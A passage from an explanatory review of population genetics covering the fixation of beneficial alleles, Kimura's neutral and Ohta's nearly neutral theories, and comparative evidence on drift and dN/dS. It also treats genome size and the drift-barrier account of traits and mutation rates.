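Taking logarithms and keeping the first two terms gives P + P²/2 ≈ (1 + s)P, so P ≈ 2s. *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) explains that neither N nor Ne appears in Haldane's answer because he assumes an infinite population, where fixation means only that the variant is never lost.

A new variant with a 1% advantage is lost about 98 times in 100, and one with a 10% advantage about 82 times, because while a variant exists in only a few copies, chance differences in offspring number among its carriers are far larger than the average benefit.

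A beneficial variant that survives early drift soon becomes unlikely to be lost. In a large population, a variant with advantage s that has reached n copies has a chance of about 1 − e^(−2sn) of eventually fixing. With s = 0.001, that is 86% from 1,000 copies and 99.8% from 3,000. In a population of a million, 3,000 copies is a frequency of only 0.3%, so the outcome is usually settled while the variant is still rare. A beneficial variant that does fix takes about (2/s) × ln N generations in a population of size N, here about 28,000, compared with about two million for a neutral one.

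Larger populations still adapt more easily, because they produce each helpful mutation more often. Suppose a mutation with s = 0.001 arises once per hundred million copies of the genome. In a population of a million, it arises every 100 generations, but only about one in 500 such mutations spreads to the whole population. The average wait for one that will spread is therefore around 50,000 generations. In a population of 10,000, the wait is about five million generations.

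This reasoning treats each variant separately. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter, estimates that it holds only when fewer than about one helpful mutation arises per 100 generations in a population of size Ne. Above that rate, helpful variants on different chromosomes compete, and increasing the population size speeds up adaptation less, possibly only with the logarithm of N. The chapter's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, grown in the laboratory for 60,000 generations, in which some mutations became very common and then disappeared as fitter clones took over. In a large population without recombination, a common helpful mutation is therefore less certain to spread through the whole population than the formula implies.

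### Advantages that change

Kimura's 1962 paper also treats a selection coefficient that varies at random between generations, for example because of the weather. Suppose an allele's advantage averages 0.1% but typically swings by ten percentage points either way. Starting at a frequency of 1% in an effectively infinite population, it has only about a 3% chance of taking over, whereas a constant advantage of 0.1% would make this practically certain. These fluctuations affect all carriers together, so they do not average out in a larger population as the luck of individual carriers does.

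An advantage can also depend on how common the variant already is. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities*, modelled mutants living among many other species. A mutant that uses resources a little differently from its parent does best while it is rare, so its advantage falls from s to s − ηf as its frequency, f, rises, where η measures the strength of the feedback. If η is larger than s, the advantage reaches zero at f = s/η, and the two types tend to coexist there. Averaged over all frequencies from 0 to 1, the advantage is s − η/2, and Li and colleagues found that mutants with s below about η/2 fix much less often than Kimura's formula predicts. Fixation is even less likely when Ne is larger, because selection favours keeping both types and the mutant needs drift to get past the point of coexistence.

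### Kimura's neutral theory

Kimura's *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, published six years after his fixation formula, based the neutral theory on the rate at which proteins change. Comparisons of haemoglobin and other proteins between species suggested that a chain of 100 amino acids changes by about one amino acid in 28 million years. Such a chain corresponds to only 300 of the roughly four billion nucleotide pairs in a mammal's genome. If the rest changed at the same rate, a mammalian species would fix a new nucleotide about every two years.

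Haldane estimated in 1957 that selection could complete about one replacement per 300 generations. To spread one allele through a population, selection has to remove the carriers of the old one, by death or by failure to reproduce. Haldane put the total number removed at about 30 times the population size, so a species that can spare 10% of its reproduction each generation needs 300 generations per replacement. Kimura concluded that most replacements must require almost no such removal, which means that they are neutral or nearly so.

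Crow raised two objections to this argument. First, if only about 10,000 genes matter, one replacement per 300 generations is enough to explain the observed rate of protein change. Second, one death can remove many inferior alleles at once, especially if selection keeps only the individuals above some standard, though he doubted that selection in nature has so sharp a cutoff. In 1995 Kimura returned to the problem and combined it with the drift threshold. If each allele needs an advantage of at least 2/Ne (in diploids) for selection to prevail, and the advantages together can't use up more than 10% of reproduction, selection can drive at most about 0.05 × Ne helpful alleles at the same time, or about 500 when Ne = 10,000. This calculation assumes that the alleles act independently, so Crow's second objection applies to it too.

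The steadiness of protein evolution was better evidence. Haemoglobin's alpha and beta chains descend from one ancestral gene. Crow reported that, of 139 amino acids compared, the human beta chain differs from the human alpha chain at 75 and from the carp alpha chain at 77. Fish and mammals have evolved very differently in form since they separated, but their alpha chains have diverged from the human beta chain by almost the same amount. Selection gives no obvious reason to expect this. Neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate, so a steady mutation rate would produce steady change.

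The rates were steady per year, but geneticists of the time thought mutation rates were more nearly constant per generation. If so, mice should have evolved much faster than elephants.

### What Ohta changed

Tomoko Ohta, who worked in Kimura's laboratory, proposed a solution that became the nearly neutral theory. In 1973 she argued that many mutations that fix are slightly harmful. They behave as neutral where Ne is small, but selection removes them where Ne is large. Kimura's theory treated most mutations as either neutral or harmful enough for selection to eliminate, and the biology of the molecule set the neutral share. In Ohta's theory, the share that behaves as neutral also depends on Ne.

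In a haploid population with Ne = 10,000, a mutation with s = −10⁻⁵ fixes about 90% as often as a neutral mutation. With Ne = 1,000,000, Ne × s is −10 and the mutation essentially never fixes.

Elephants have longer generations than mice and so fewer mutations per year, but large animals also tend to have small populations, which fix a larger share of slightly harmful mutations. The two effects partly cancel. In an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Ohta 1973*, Ohta called this probably the most original part of her research. She knew from working with Kimura's formula that the fixation probability changes continuously as the selection coefficient passes through zero, so a sharp division between neutral and harmful mutations made little sense to her. Kimura was unhappy with the idea, and she sent off the 1973 paper without showing it to him.

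Critics objected that such small selection coefficients could have no effect, and that genes would deteriorate without limit if harmful mutations kept fixing. The first objection overlooks how the effects of weak selection accumulate over many generations in a large population. Ohta answered the second, more serious objection with the example of RNA molecules, whose strands fold and pair with each other. After one mutation weakens a pair, a second mutation that restores the pairing can be beneficial. Deterioration therefore creates opportunities for repair, and asking where the two balance leads to the drift barrier.

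### The distribution of fitness effects

How much Ohta's change matters depends on the distribution of fitness effects, the proportions of new mutations that have each value of s. Consider two haploid species, one with Ne = 10⁴ and the other with Ne = 10⁸, so their thresholds are about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. If 30% of mutations have no effect and the other 70% reduce fitness by 1%, the same 30% are effectively neutral in both species, so Ne makes no difference. Now suppose that 30% have no effect, 40% reduce fitness by between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, and 30% reduce it by more. Then 70% of mutations are effectively neutral in the first species and 30% in the second.

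Real distributions are presumably smoother. If the share of mutations that do less harm than x is proportional to x^b for small x, the share that is effectively neutral is proportional to Ne^(−b). With b = 0.2, the effectively neutral share is about six times larger in the species with the small population than in the one with the large population. With b close to zero, it is nearly the same in both.

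*Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* gives several reasons to think that very small effects are common:

- In mutation-accumulation experiments, researchers found each new generation from only one or two individuals, which leaves selection almost powerless against effects below about 25%. Growth and other components of fitness slowly decline, and most mutations appear to change fitness by less than 1%, nearly always for the worse.
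- Allele frequencies in wild multicellular species suggest that 10% to 50% of mutations do less than 10⁻⁵ of harm. Many of these studies cover only mutations that change a protein, so the figure for whole genomes is probably higher.
- A cell pays for the materials in its DNA. From its energy budget, biologists can calculate that inserting a few extra nucleotides costs far less than 10⁻⁵ of its growth rate, unless the insertion also disrupts something.

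The last of these is the most direct for tiny effects because it doesn't require detecting them in living populations. A fitness difference of 10⁻⁵ changes the ratio of two competing strains by only 1% in 1,000 generations, so competition experiments can't measure it in practice. Mutation-accumulation experiments can show that many effects are small, but they can't distinguish 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻⁷.

Across species, Ne ranges from about 10⁴ to 10⁹, so the mutations that selection can act on in some species but not in others have effects between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴. According to the chapter, many such mutations undoubtedly exist, but nobody knows what fraction have effects below 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸. Most of the evidence also concerns the effect of random mutations on overall fitness, and provides little information about how many of them alter any particular trait.

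## Do small populations accumulate slightly harmful changes?

Small populations do accumulate slightly harmful changes, but the effect is modest. A species with a tenth of another's effective population size might fix slightly harmful protein changes one and a half to three times as often, and other processes can hide a difference of that size. The evidence is better for harmful variants still present within a species than for changes that have fixed. It is weakest for the claim that small populations evolve larger genomes.

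### Protein-changing and silent substitutions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each specified by three neighbouring nucleotides in a gene. Most amino acids can be specified by more than one triplet, so some mutations change the protein and others are silent. When biologists compare the same gene in two species, they calculate dN, the number of protein-changing substitutions per site where one could occur, and dS, the equivalent for silent substitutions.

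Silent mutations are roughly neutral, so they fix at the mutation rate in populations of any size. Protein-changing mutations fix at the mutation rate multiplied by their average chance of fixation relative to a neutral mutation. Dividing dN by dS cancels both the mutation rate and the time since the species separated, which leaves

dN/dS = the average of 2Ne × s / (1 − e^(−2Ne × s)),

taken over all new protein-changing mutations. Suppose 80% of these mutations are fatal and 20% have no effect. Then dN/dS is 0.20 at any Ne. Now suppose that half of the harmless ones instead reduce fitness by 10⁻⁵. With Ne = 10,000 they fix about 90% as often as neutral mutations and dN/dS is 0.19, while with Ne = 1,000,000 they almost never fix and dN/dS is 0.10.

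When the distribution of harmful fitness effects is smooth, dN/dS is proportional to Ne^(−b), where b is the exponent introduced above for that distribution. A tenfold smaller Ne then raises dN/dS by a factor of about 1.6 if b = 0.2 and about 3.2 if b = 0.5.

Helpful mutations complicate this because they also add to dN. If large populations fix more of them, the two effects change dN/dS in opposite directions. James, Lanfear and Eyre-Walker (2016), in *Molecular Evolutionary Consequences of Island Colonization*, conclude that theory gives no clear prediction for how Ne affects dN/dS. They prefer πN/πS, the same ratio calculated from variants still present within a species. Helpful variants spread too quickly to contribute much to πN, whereas slightly harmful ones can persist for a long time before selection or drift removes them.

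Much of the classic evidence for neutral theory can't test Ohta's version of it, because both versions predict the same thing.

| Observation | If mutations are either neutral or clearly harmful | If many mutations are slightly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever Ne is | Expected | Expected |
| Small populations have less silent diversity | Expected | Expected |
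| dN/dS is well below 1 | Expected | Expected |
| πN/πS is higher in small populations | Not expected | Expected |
| dN/dS is higher in small populations | Not expected | Expected, unless adaptation masks it |

### Comparisons across animals

Primates live longer than rodents, have smaller populations and have a higher dN/dS. James and colleagues cite a value about 90% higher, while *Selective constraints in cold-region wild boars may defuse the effects of small* gives a ratio of 1.5 for human and orangutan compared with mouse and rat.

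Galtier (2016), in *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis*, compared 44 pairs of animal species, from primates to sea urchins and butterflies, using silent diversity as a stand-in for Ne. Species with more diversity had lower dN/dS (correlation −0.64). When Galtier split dN/dS into adaptive and non-adaptive parts, the non-adaptive part rose as diversity fell, as Ohta's theory predicts, while the adaptive part showed no significant trend across the full set of species.

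*A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) estimated Ne for 120 species from their genetic diversity and directly measured mutation rates. Median Ne was 61,000 in mammals and 16 million in protists, which are mostly single-celled. Species with smaller Ne generally had higher πN/πS.

Other comparisons have not found the expected pattern. *Kr/Kc but not dN/dS correlates positively with body mass in birds* reports no link between dN/dS and body mass, although larger birds should have smaller populations. One possible reason is GC-biased gene conversion, a bias in DNA repair during recombination that favours the nucleotides G and C over A and T. It can distort dN/dS because it spreads variants much as selection would, including at silent sites. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory*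 argues that this has hidden the expected pattern in birds. Body size is also a rough guide to Ne. *Random genetic drift sets an upper limit on mRNA splicing accuracy* finds that body length, longevity and dN/dS, all common stand-ins for Ne, are only loosely correlated across 53 animal species.

Comparing Ne between species is informative only if mutations have similar fitness effects in each. Mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments of animal cells, have their own genes, which have a low Ne and little or no recombination. *Purifying selection in mitochondria, free-living and obligate intracellular proteobacteria* reports that selection nevertheless removes slightly harmful changes from these genes more effectively than from the matching genes of bacteria with huge populations. This may be because a mutation in a mitochondrial gene harms an animal more than the equivalent mutation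 harms a bacterium.

### Island and mainland species

A given mutation should have more similar effects on fitness in closely related species than in distantly related ones. Islands provide many closely related pairs, because an island species usually has a close mainland relative with a far larger range.

James and colleagues collected 112 island–mainland comparisons, in which the average island range was 0.14% of the mainland one. They found no significant difference in dN/dS (0.10 on islands against 0.087 on the mainland) or in the share of diversity that changes proteins. Island species had 31% less silent diversity on average, but this difference disappeared when a few recent colonists with no silent diversity were excluded.

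Most of these comparisons used a single gene, usually a mitochondrial one, with sequences averaging 750 nucleotides. James and colleagues calculated that, assuming b = 0.5, they would still have detected a difference if island species had less than half the Ne of their mainland relatives. But their data allow island dN/dS to be up to 33% higher, so if b = 0.2, the test could have missed an island Ne only a quarter as large.

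*Island songbirds as windows into evolution in small populations* (Leroy, Rousselle and colleagues, 2021) used far more data per species. It compared about 6,500 genes in 295 whole genomes from 14 island and 11 mainland songbird species. Average Ne over the past million years was about 95,000 on islands and 362,000 on the mainland. πN/πS was 0.201 on islands and 0.145 on the mainland, a difference that remained significant after allowing for shared ancestry. πN/πS was therefore 39% higher where Ne was 3.8 times lower, which implies b of about 0.24, within the usual range.

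If only harmful changes mattered, dN/dS should have been higher on the islands by a similar proportion. It was 0.194 on the islands and 0.187 on the mainland, which is not a significant difference. Leroy and colleagues estimate that the non-adaptive part of dN/dS was 0.063 higher on islands and the adaptive part 0.056 lower, so the two nearly cancelled out. James and colleagues had warned about this masking. However, neither of these two differences was significant once the analysis allowed for shared ancestry. dN/dS also includes changes that fixed before the birds reached the islands.

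Nine of the 14 island birds are Darwin's finches, which descend from a single colonisation, so the study has fewer independent cases than species. The difference in πN/πS was larger in genes with little recombination, where selection on one variant interferes most with selection on its neighbours, but it was also present in genes with frequent recombination.

### Endangered species

A species that has recently become rare is a poor test of the theory, because harmful changes take many generations to become fixed. The four threatened birds in the songbird study had neither less diversity nor a higher πN/πS than the other island species.

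Rogers, Wares and Garner (2025), in *Genome evolution in an endangered freshwater mussel*, sequenced *Elliptio spinosa*, a mussel from the US state of Georgia that no one has seen in the wild since 2011, and compared it with *Elliptio crassidens*, a common relative. A version of πN/πS, calculated from differences between the two gene copies within one animal, was 0.40 in the endangered mussel, about 24% higher than the 0.322 in the common one. The endangered mussel's genes also duplicated at a 46% higher rate. Extra gene copies are usually neutral or slightly harmful, so small populations should accumulate more of them.

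Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, are also usually slightly harmful, but they showed the opposite pattern. Recently copied elements made up 101 million nucleotides of the endangered mussel's genome and 711 million of the common mussel's.

*E. spinosa* began to decline only in the 1940s, and Rogers and colleagues put its earlier Ne at about 280,000. The two species differ less than twofold in diversity. The higher ratio therefore probably reflects a somewhat smaller population over a very long time, and provides little evidence about the effects of the recent collapse. Because the comparison uses essentially one genome per species, the ratio could also reflect some other difference between them.

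Small populations don't necessarily deteriorate until they die out. According to *Island species as models for small population biology and conservation*, many island populations with an Ne below 100 have lasted for millions of years. Only 4% of the studies it reviewed had measured the burden of harmful variants, so there is little evidence on how these populations persist.

### Switching selection off in the laboratory

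Species always differ in more than Ne, which complicates comparisons between them. Mutation-accumulation experiments, which breed each line from one or two randomly chosen parents per generation, avoid this problem because all the lines start from the same ancestor.

In a self-fertilising worm, a new mutation starts in one of the parent's two gene copies. A quarter of the offspring inherit no copy, half inherit one and a quarter inherit two. If the researcher picks a single offspring at random each generation, the mutation has a 50% chance of eventually becoming fixed, and this chance barely changes if the mutation reduces fitness by a few percent. Only mutations that kill or nearly sterilise their carriers reliably disappear.

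Fitness falls steadily under these conditions. In 1964, Terumi Mukai reported that fruit flies lost about 0.4% of their viability per generation from mutations on the second chromosome, which holds about 40% of the genome. That suggests a loss of about 1% per generation for the whole genome, although critics later questioned his controls. In 1999, Larissa Vassilieva and Michael Lynch reported that the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* lost about 0.1% of its fitness per generation. Over 200 generations, losing 0.1% per generation reduces fitness by 18%, and losing 1% reduces it by 87%.

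The same decline could come from many mild mutations or a few severe ones. If each line gains U harmful mutations per generation, and each lowers fitness by s, average fitness falls by U × s per generation while the variance between lines grows by U × s². A loss of 0.1% per generation could mean one mutation every ten generations that lowers fitness by 1%, or one every 200 generations that lowers it by 20%. The variance grows 20 times as fast in the second case. Dividing the growth in variance by the fall in fitness gives an estimate of s, and dividing the fall in fitness by s gives U. When mutations differ in their effects, this method overestimates the average effect and underestimates the number of mutations, so it tends to miss the very mild ones that matter most to Ohta's theory.

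The decline in fitness shows that mutations are harmful on average and that selection normally removes many of them. It doesn't show that many are only slightly harmful, because fitness would also fall if every harmful mutation reduced it by 5%. Mutations that harmful would almost never fix in wild populations, even where Ne is only a few thousand.

Some natural lineages come closer to the laboratory conditions. Howe and Denver (2008), in *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, studied wild strains of a related worm whose mitochondria had lost pieces of DNA. Strains with these deletions in a larger share of their mitochondria produced fewer offspring. Some strains also had mutations that probably reduce the number of damaged mitochondria, which fits Ohta's argument that deterioration creates opportunities for repair.

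### Do small populations have larger genomes?

Animal genomes range from 20 million nucleotides in a nematode to 120 billion in a lungfish, and the difference is mostly DNA that does not encode proteins. In 2003 Michael Lynch and John Conery proposed that much of this extra DNA is slightly harmful and accumulates where Ne is too small for selection to remove it.

Inserted DNA can be slightly harmful because it adds sites where harmful mutations can occur. Suppose an insertion stays harmless only while n of its nucleotides remain unchanged. A carrier's descendants then suffer a damaging mutation with probability n × u per generation, where u is the mutation rate per nucleotide, so the insertion's selective disadvantage, s, is about n × u. Silent diversity, π, is about 2 × Ne × u in a haploid population, so Ne × s is about n × π/2. With n = 25 and the bacterial average of π = 0.10, Ne × s is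 1.25, and the insertion fixes about a fifth as often as a neutral one. In a vertebrate with π = 0.01, Ne × s is 0.125, and the insertion fixes almost 90% as often as a neutral one.

Lynch and Conery found the predicted trend across species ranging from bacteria to mammals. Critics objected that related species share a history and so are not independent data points. Mammals have small populations and large genomes, while insects tend to have large populations and small genomes. A graph with hundreds of mammals and insects would show a strong trend even if the cause were a single change in the ancestor of one group, unrelated to population size.

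Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, tested whether drift explains differences in genome size across 807 animal species, using dN/dS as a measure of long-term drift. In a simple comparison, dN/dS accounted for 27.5% of the variation in genome size. This fell to 0.1% when they compared differences between neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree, so that each split counted once. Transposable elements still accounted for about 42% of the variation after the same correction. So these elements make genomes larger, but drift doesn't seem to determine how many a species has. In fishes, species with more drift had slightly more of them, as Lynch and Conery's argument predicts, but in mammals the trend was the opposite.

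dN/dS is a noisy measure of drift, and noise weakens correlations. But Lewin and Eyre-Walker, with their separate estimates of Ne, also found no link to genome size after correcting for shared ancestry.

Lynch and Conery's argument could still hold on a larger scale. Diversity averages about 0.03 in invertebrates, so Ne × s for the insertion described above would be below 0.4 in most animals, and drift would largely decide its fate in those animals. The larger contrast is between animals and bacteria, but that comparison contains few independent evolutionary changes, so the objection about shared history is hard to answer.

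### How much of molecular evolution is neutral?

In 2018 the geneticists Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued that genome data had overwhelmingly rejected the neutral theory. They cited the many protein changes that seemed to be adaptive and the effects of linked selection on diversity. Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues replied in 2019 that the neutral theory had always allowed for the removal of harmful mutations and for occasional adaptation, and that Kern and Hahn had rejected a version of the theory that its supporters did not hold.

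Biologists estimate adaptive protein change with a method that John McDonald and Martin Kreitman introduced in 1991. Variation within a species shows how many protein-changing mutations selection tolerates. Biologists use this to predict dN/dS without adaptation, and treat any excess as adaptive. If they predict 0.10 and observe 0.20, about half of the protein changes were adaptive.

The estimated share of protein changes that are adaptive varies widely between species. Galtier cites estimates above one half for fruit flies and close to zero for apes. *Evidence for Pervasive Adaptive Protein Evolution in Wild Mice* puts the share in the human family at no more than about 10%, and describes the high estimates for microbes, flies and mice as a serious challenge to the neutralist view. Galtier's own data suggest that adaptive changes dominate protein evolution in most animals, with primates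 as the main exception.

With this method, a change in population size can look like adaptation. A species that was once small fixed many slightly harmful changes. If it later grew, selection removed most such variants from the present population, so the predicted dN/dS is too low for the earlier period and the old harmful changes look adaptive. Jensen and colleagues stressed complications of this kind. Galtier's simulations included long-term changes in Ne and still gave fairly accurate estimates, so this problem alone probably doesn't explain the high figures.

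Some of the disagreement is about which changes to count. Only about 1% of a mammal's genome codes for proteins. Kimura's original calculation concerned substitutions across the whole genome, and most of those could be neutral even if every protein change in mammals were adaptive. Fruit flies have much more compact genomes, so selection affects a larger share of their DNA.

Later work has strengthened the case for Ohta's nearly neutral theory over a strict division into neutral and clearly harmful mutations. The songbird data and Lewin and Eyre-Walker's comparison both show πN/πS rising as Ne falls, which would not happen if slightly harmful mutations were rare. Leroy and colleagues also found the island effect in both low- and high-recombination genes, so linked selection does not overturn the prediction.

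Whether large populations also adapt faster is still unclear. Across all 44 of Galtier's species pairs, the rate of adaptive change was unrelated to diversity, and in the 26 species with the largest samples it was lower where diversity was higher. In the songbirds, the rate rose with diversity.

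## What is the drift barrier, and where does a trait settle?

The drift barrier is the level of a trait beyond which further improvements are too small for selection to favour at a given Ne. A trait tends to settle near that level, short of its physical limit, because most mutations that affect it make it worse. Michael Lynch proposed the idea, which extends Ohta's theory from the fate of single mutations to the quality of whole traits, such as the accuracy of an enzyme.

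Suppose an enzyme's flaws reduce its carriers' fitness by 1%. A mutation that removes a tenth of those flaws raises fitness by 0.1%. Once the flaws reduce fitness by only 0.01%, removing a tenth of them raises it by just 0.001%. With Ne = 10,000, the threshold of 1/Ne is 0.01%, so selection strongly favours the first improvement and hardly affects the second. According to *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016), selection refines a trait until the next improvement is barely more likely to fix than a neutral mutation.

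Selection can also fail to remove slightly harmful mutations. When an enzyme's flaws reduce fitness by 0.01%, a mutation that makes those flaws a tenth worse reduces it by only another 0.001%, so drift can fix the mutation in the population. If harmful mutations are more common than helpful ones, the enzyme gets worse until each mutation affects fitness enough for selection to offset the difference.

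### A trait with two states

The simplest model has one position in the DNA with two versions, good and bad. The good version has a fitness advantage of s. Mutation turns good into bad at rate u per copy per generation, and bad into good at rate v. The population is haploid, and mutation is so rare that all individuals nearly always carry the same version. The population switches versions when a new mutant fixes.

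While everyone is good, N × u bad variants arise per generation. While everyone is bad, N × v good variants arise. A population that has switched to bad must switch back before it can do so again, so over a long period the two kinds of switch are equally frequent:

(share of time good) × N × u × (chance that a bad variant fixes) = (share of time bad) × N × v × (chance that a good variant fixes).

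By Kimura's formula, a good variant is about e^(2Ns) times as likely to fix as a bad one. Rearranging gives

time good / time bad = (v/u) × e^(2Ns).

In a real population, Ne replaces N in the exponent. Here is the share of time in the good state when s = 0.00001.

| Harmful errors per helpful error (u/v) | No selection | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
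| 10 | 9% | 11% | 42% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.2% | 7% | almost 100% |

In the middle row, errors are ten times more likely to harm than to help. At N = 10,000, 2Ns is 0.2 and e^0.2 is 1.22, so the ratio of good to bad is 0.122 and the population is in the good state about 11% of the time, compared with 9% under mutation alone. It spends the other 89% in the bad state, even though the good state is better in every generation, because mutation bias sets the outcome when selection cannot act on a difference.

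These shares depend on u and v only through their ratio. If copying became ten times more accurate in both directions, the population would switch less often but spend the same share of its time in each state. The two states are equally common when 2Ns = ln(u/v), so raising the bias from 10 to 100 only doubles the population size at which selection takes over, from N ≈ 115,000 to N ≈ 230,000.

These are long-run averages. If u is 10⁻⁸ and v is 10⁻⁹, a position in a population of 10,000 stays good for about 110 million generations at a time and bad for about 900 million. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting the state of one position in one species. It is more useful for the average over many similar positions, but even that average can take a few hundred million generations to approach its final value after Ne changes.

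The model also resolves the old objection that, under Ohta's theory, genes would deteriorate without limit. As a gene deteriorates, more helpful changes become possible. These are rarer than harmful changes but more likely to fix, and at the balance the two kinds fix equally often. Some helpful changes therefore keep fixing even in an environment that never changes. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* adds that species under identical selection can end up in different states, and that they differ most when the good and bad states are equally common.

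The formula assumes that mutations are rare. Once more than about one new variant arises per 100 generations, several versions coexist, and for a given Ne × s the good version is less common than the formula predicts. When variants arise every generation and selection is weak, the share of the good version can approach the value that mutation alone would produce.

### Traits with many positions

The same balance determines where the enzyme settles. Let F be the fitness the enzyme loses to its flaws. Suppose each mutation raises or lowers F by a tenth, so that its effect on fitness is 0.1F, and that harmful mutations are ten times as common as helpful ones. The enzyme is then as likely to get worse as to get better when e^(2Ne × 0.1F) = 10, which gives F ≈ 11.5/Ne. With Ne = 10,000, the enzyme's flaws reduce fitness by 0.12%, and with Ne = 100 million, the loss is ten thousand times smaller.

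A bias of 100 would only double F. The size of the steps matters more. If each mutation changed F by a hundredth of its value, F would settle at about 115/Ne, ten times further from perfection, because drift overwhelms selection on small steps sooner as the trait improves. So a trait that changes in very small steps may end up worse than one that changes in larger steps.

The number of ways to build a trait also affects where it settles. Suppose two positions affect a trait, and fitness would be highest with 1.5 good versions. No individual can have 1.5, and having one or two is equally fit. There are two ways to have one good version and only one way to have two, so without mutation bias the population has one twice as often as two. If harmful mutations are ten times as likely as beneficial ones, it has one 20 times as often as two. In *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, the average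 number of good versions in this example stays close to one even at a very large Ne, because selection cannot favor one of two equally fit states at any population size.

In real genomes, selection at one position interferes with selection at its neighbours. Nearly all unlinked positions with s = 10⁻⁵ should be good once N exceeds 500,000. In the chapter's simulations of a large block of positions that are always inherited together, the vast majority are still bad at that size. Devi, Speyer and Lynch (2022), in *The Divergence of Mean Phenotypes Under Persistent Directional Selection*, found that with linkage the change from mostly bad to mostly good takes several powers of ten in N, compared with about one without linkage. They used the share of good positions in their simulations to solve the good-bad formula for Ne. By that method, a population of a million in which 42% of positions are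 good, with the bias of 10 and the s used above, has an Ne of only 100,000. Plotted against Ne instead of N, the change is again fairly abrupt.

Differences in s also spread the improvement over a wider range of Ne. If a trait depends on some positions with s = 10⁻⁴ and others with s = 10⁻⁸, the first become mostly good at an Ne around 10⁴ and the second only at around 10⁸. Across that range, species with a larger Ne should have a somewhat better version of the trait.

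### The mutation rate as a trait

Lynch applied this argument to the mutation rate in *Evolution of the mutation rate* (2010). Mutations in the genes for proteins that copy and repair DNA can change how accurate those proteins are. A variant that raises the mutation rate is a mutator, and one that lowers it is an antimutator. Even if a mutator does its carrier no direct harm, it creates harmful mutations elsewhere in the genome. Selection against those mutations makes the mutator rarer only to the extent that it is still in the same individuals as they are.

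In a sexual species, the two soon separate. Suppose a mutator adds an average of ΔU harmful mutations to each egg or sperm that carries it, and each lowers fitness by a proportion d. Most of them are on other chromosomes, so each has a one-in-two chance of entering the next egg or sperm along with the mutator. A copy of the mutator therefore has ΔU extra mutations from the latest generation, half as many left from the one before, a quarter from the one before that, and so on. These add up to 2 × ΔU, so the mutator's disadvantage is

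s ≈ 2 × d × ΔU.

Published versions differ by a factor of up to two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in d and ΔU.

In a strictly asexual population, the mutations stay with the mutator until selection removes them, which takes about 1/d generations. The extra mutations build up to ΔU/d, and since each costs d, the disadvantage is

s ≈ ΔU.

In the asexual population, the harm done by each mutation cancels out of the mutator's disadvantage, because milder mutations persist for longer. With ΔU = 0.001 and d = 0.001, the mutator has a disadvantage of 0.000002 in the sexual population, so selection can act against it above an Ne of about 500,000. In the asexual population the disadvantage is 0.001, and selection can act against it above an Ne of about 1,000.

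Saeidi, Sella and colleagues (2026) apply the sexual version to humans in *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans*. They assume an ancestral Ne of 20,000 and strong selection on 8% of the genome, where each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 0.05%. Under these assumptions, selection on a mutator clearly outweighs drift if a parent with two copies passes on about three or more extra mutations. At about 0.3 extra mutations, selection and drift are roughly equal. At the mutation rate they use, a child has about 75 new mutations, so drift could fix variants that each raise this number by up to about 0.4%.

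Lynch estimated more roughly that, in multicellular species, an antimutator would have to cut the harmful mutation rate by much more than 1%, and perhaps by 10%, for selection to promote it. He doubted that changing one amino acid in a repair protein would often reduce the rate that much.

One such mutator hardly matters, but dozens of genes affect DNA copying and repair. If mutations in these genes usually reduce accuracy, mutators should accumulate until the mutation rate is high enough for selection to balance them. The fitness effect of a given percentage change in accuracy is proportional to the number of harmful mutations, so the genome-wide harmful mutation rate should settle at a level inversely proportional to Ne. If two species have the same Ne but one has ten times as many functional positions, that species should have a tenth of the mutation rate at each position.

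If only drift and selection against harmful mutations set mutation rates, asexual species should have much lower rates than sexual ones with the same Ne. In an asexual species with Ne = 10⁸, an antimutator that prevented just one harmful mutation per hundred million genomes would be at the threshold of selection. But asexual mutators can also benefit from the helpful mutations they create. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* cites many experiments in which mutators spread in this way. In sexual populations, recombination should soon separate a mutator from a helpful mutation. In one of the long-running *E. coli* populations, a mutator strain appeared near the middle of the experiment and may have spread with a beneficial mutation it had caused.

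*Estimation of the SNP Mutation Rate in Two Vegetatively Propagating Species* reports low mutation rates in two species of duckweed, small floating plants that rarely reproduce sexually. This is consistent with strong selection against alleles that raise the mutation rate. The theory also predicts a higher rate in the species that has sex more often, but the measured rates did not differ significantly.

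A mutator's disadvantage also depends on when it acts. Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, consider a mutator that adds mutations to eggs and sperm in every year of adult life. It causes more mutations per generation in a long-lived species, so the strength of selection relative to drift depends on Ne multiplied by the generation time, g. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Ne falls roughly as 1/√g, so the product still rises with g, and long-lived species should be better at removing these mutators despite their smaller populations.

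The main rival theory is that selection itself may favour some errors, because careful copying slows reproduction or uses energy. Lynch's formula can include this disadvantage by subtracting it from an antimutator's advantage. The mutation rate would then stop falling at some point even in an infinite population, whereas with drift alone it would keep falling as Ne rose, until it reached a physical limit. Sung and colleagues point out that experimenters have improved copying accuracy in microbes without slowing their growth much, which counts against a large disadvantage.

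Models of the drift barrier usually treat extra inherited mutations as a mutator's only effect. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, note that a mutator may also have useful side effects, or cause cancer through mutations in the rest of the body. Either would change the strength of selection on the mutator even if Ne stayed the same.

### Enzymes, protein stability and other traits

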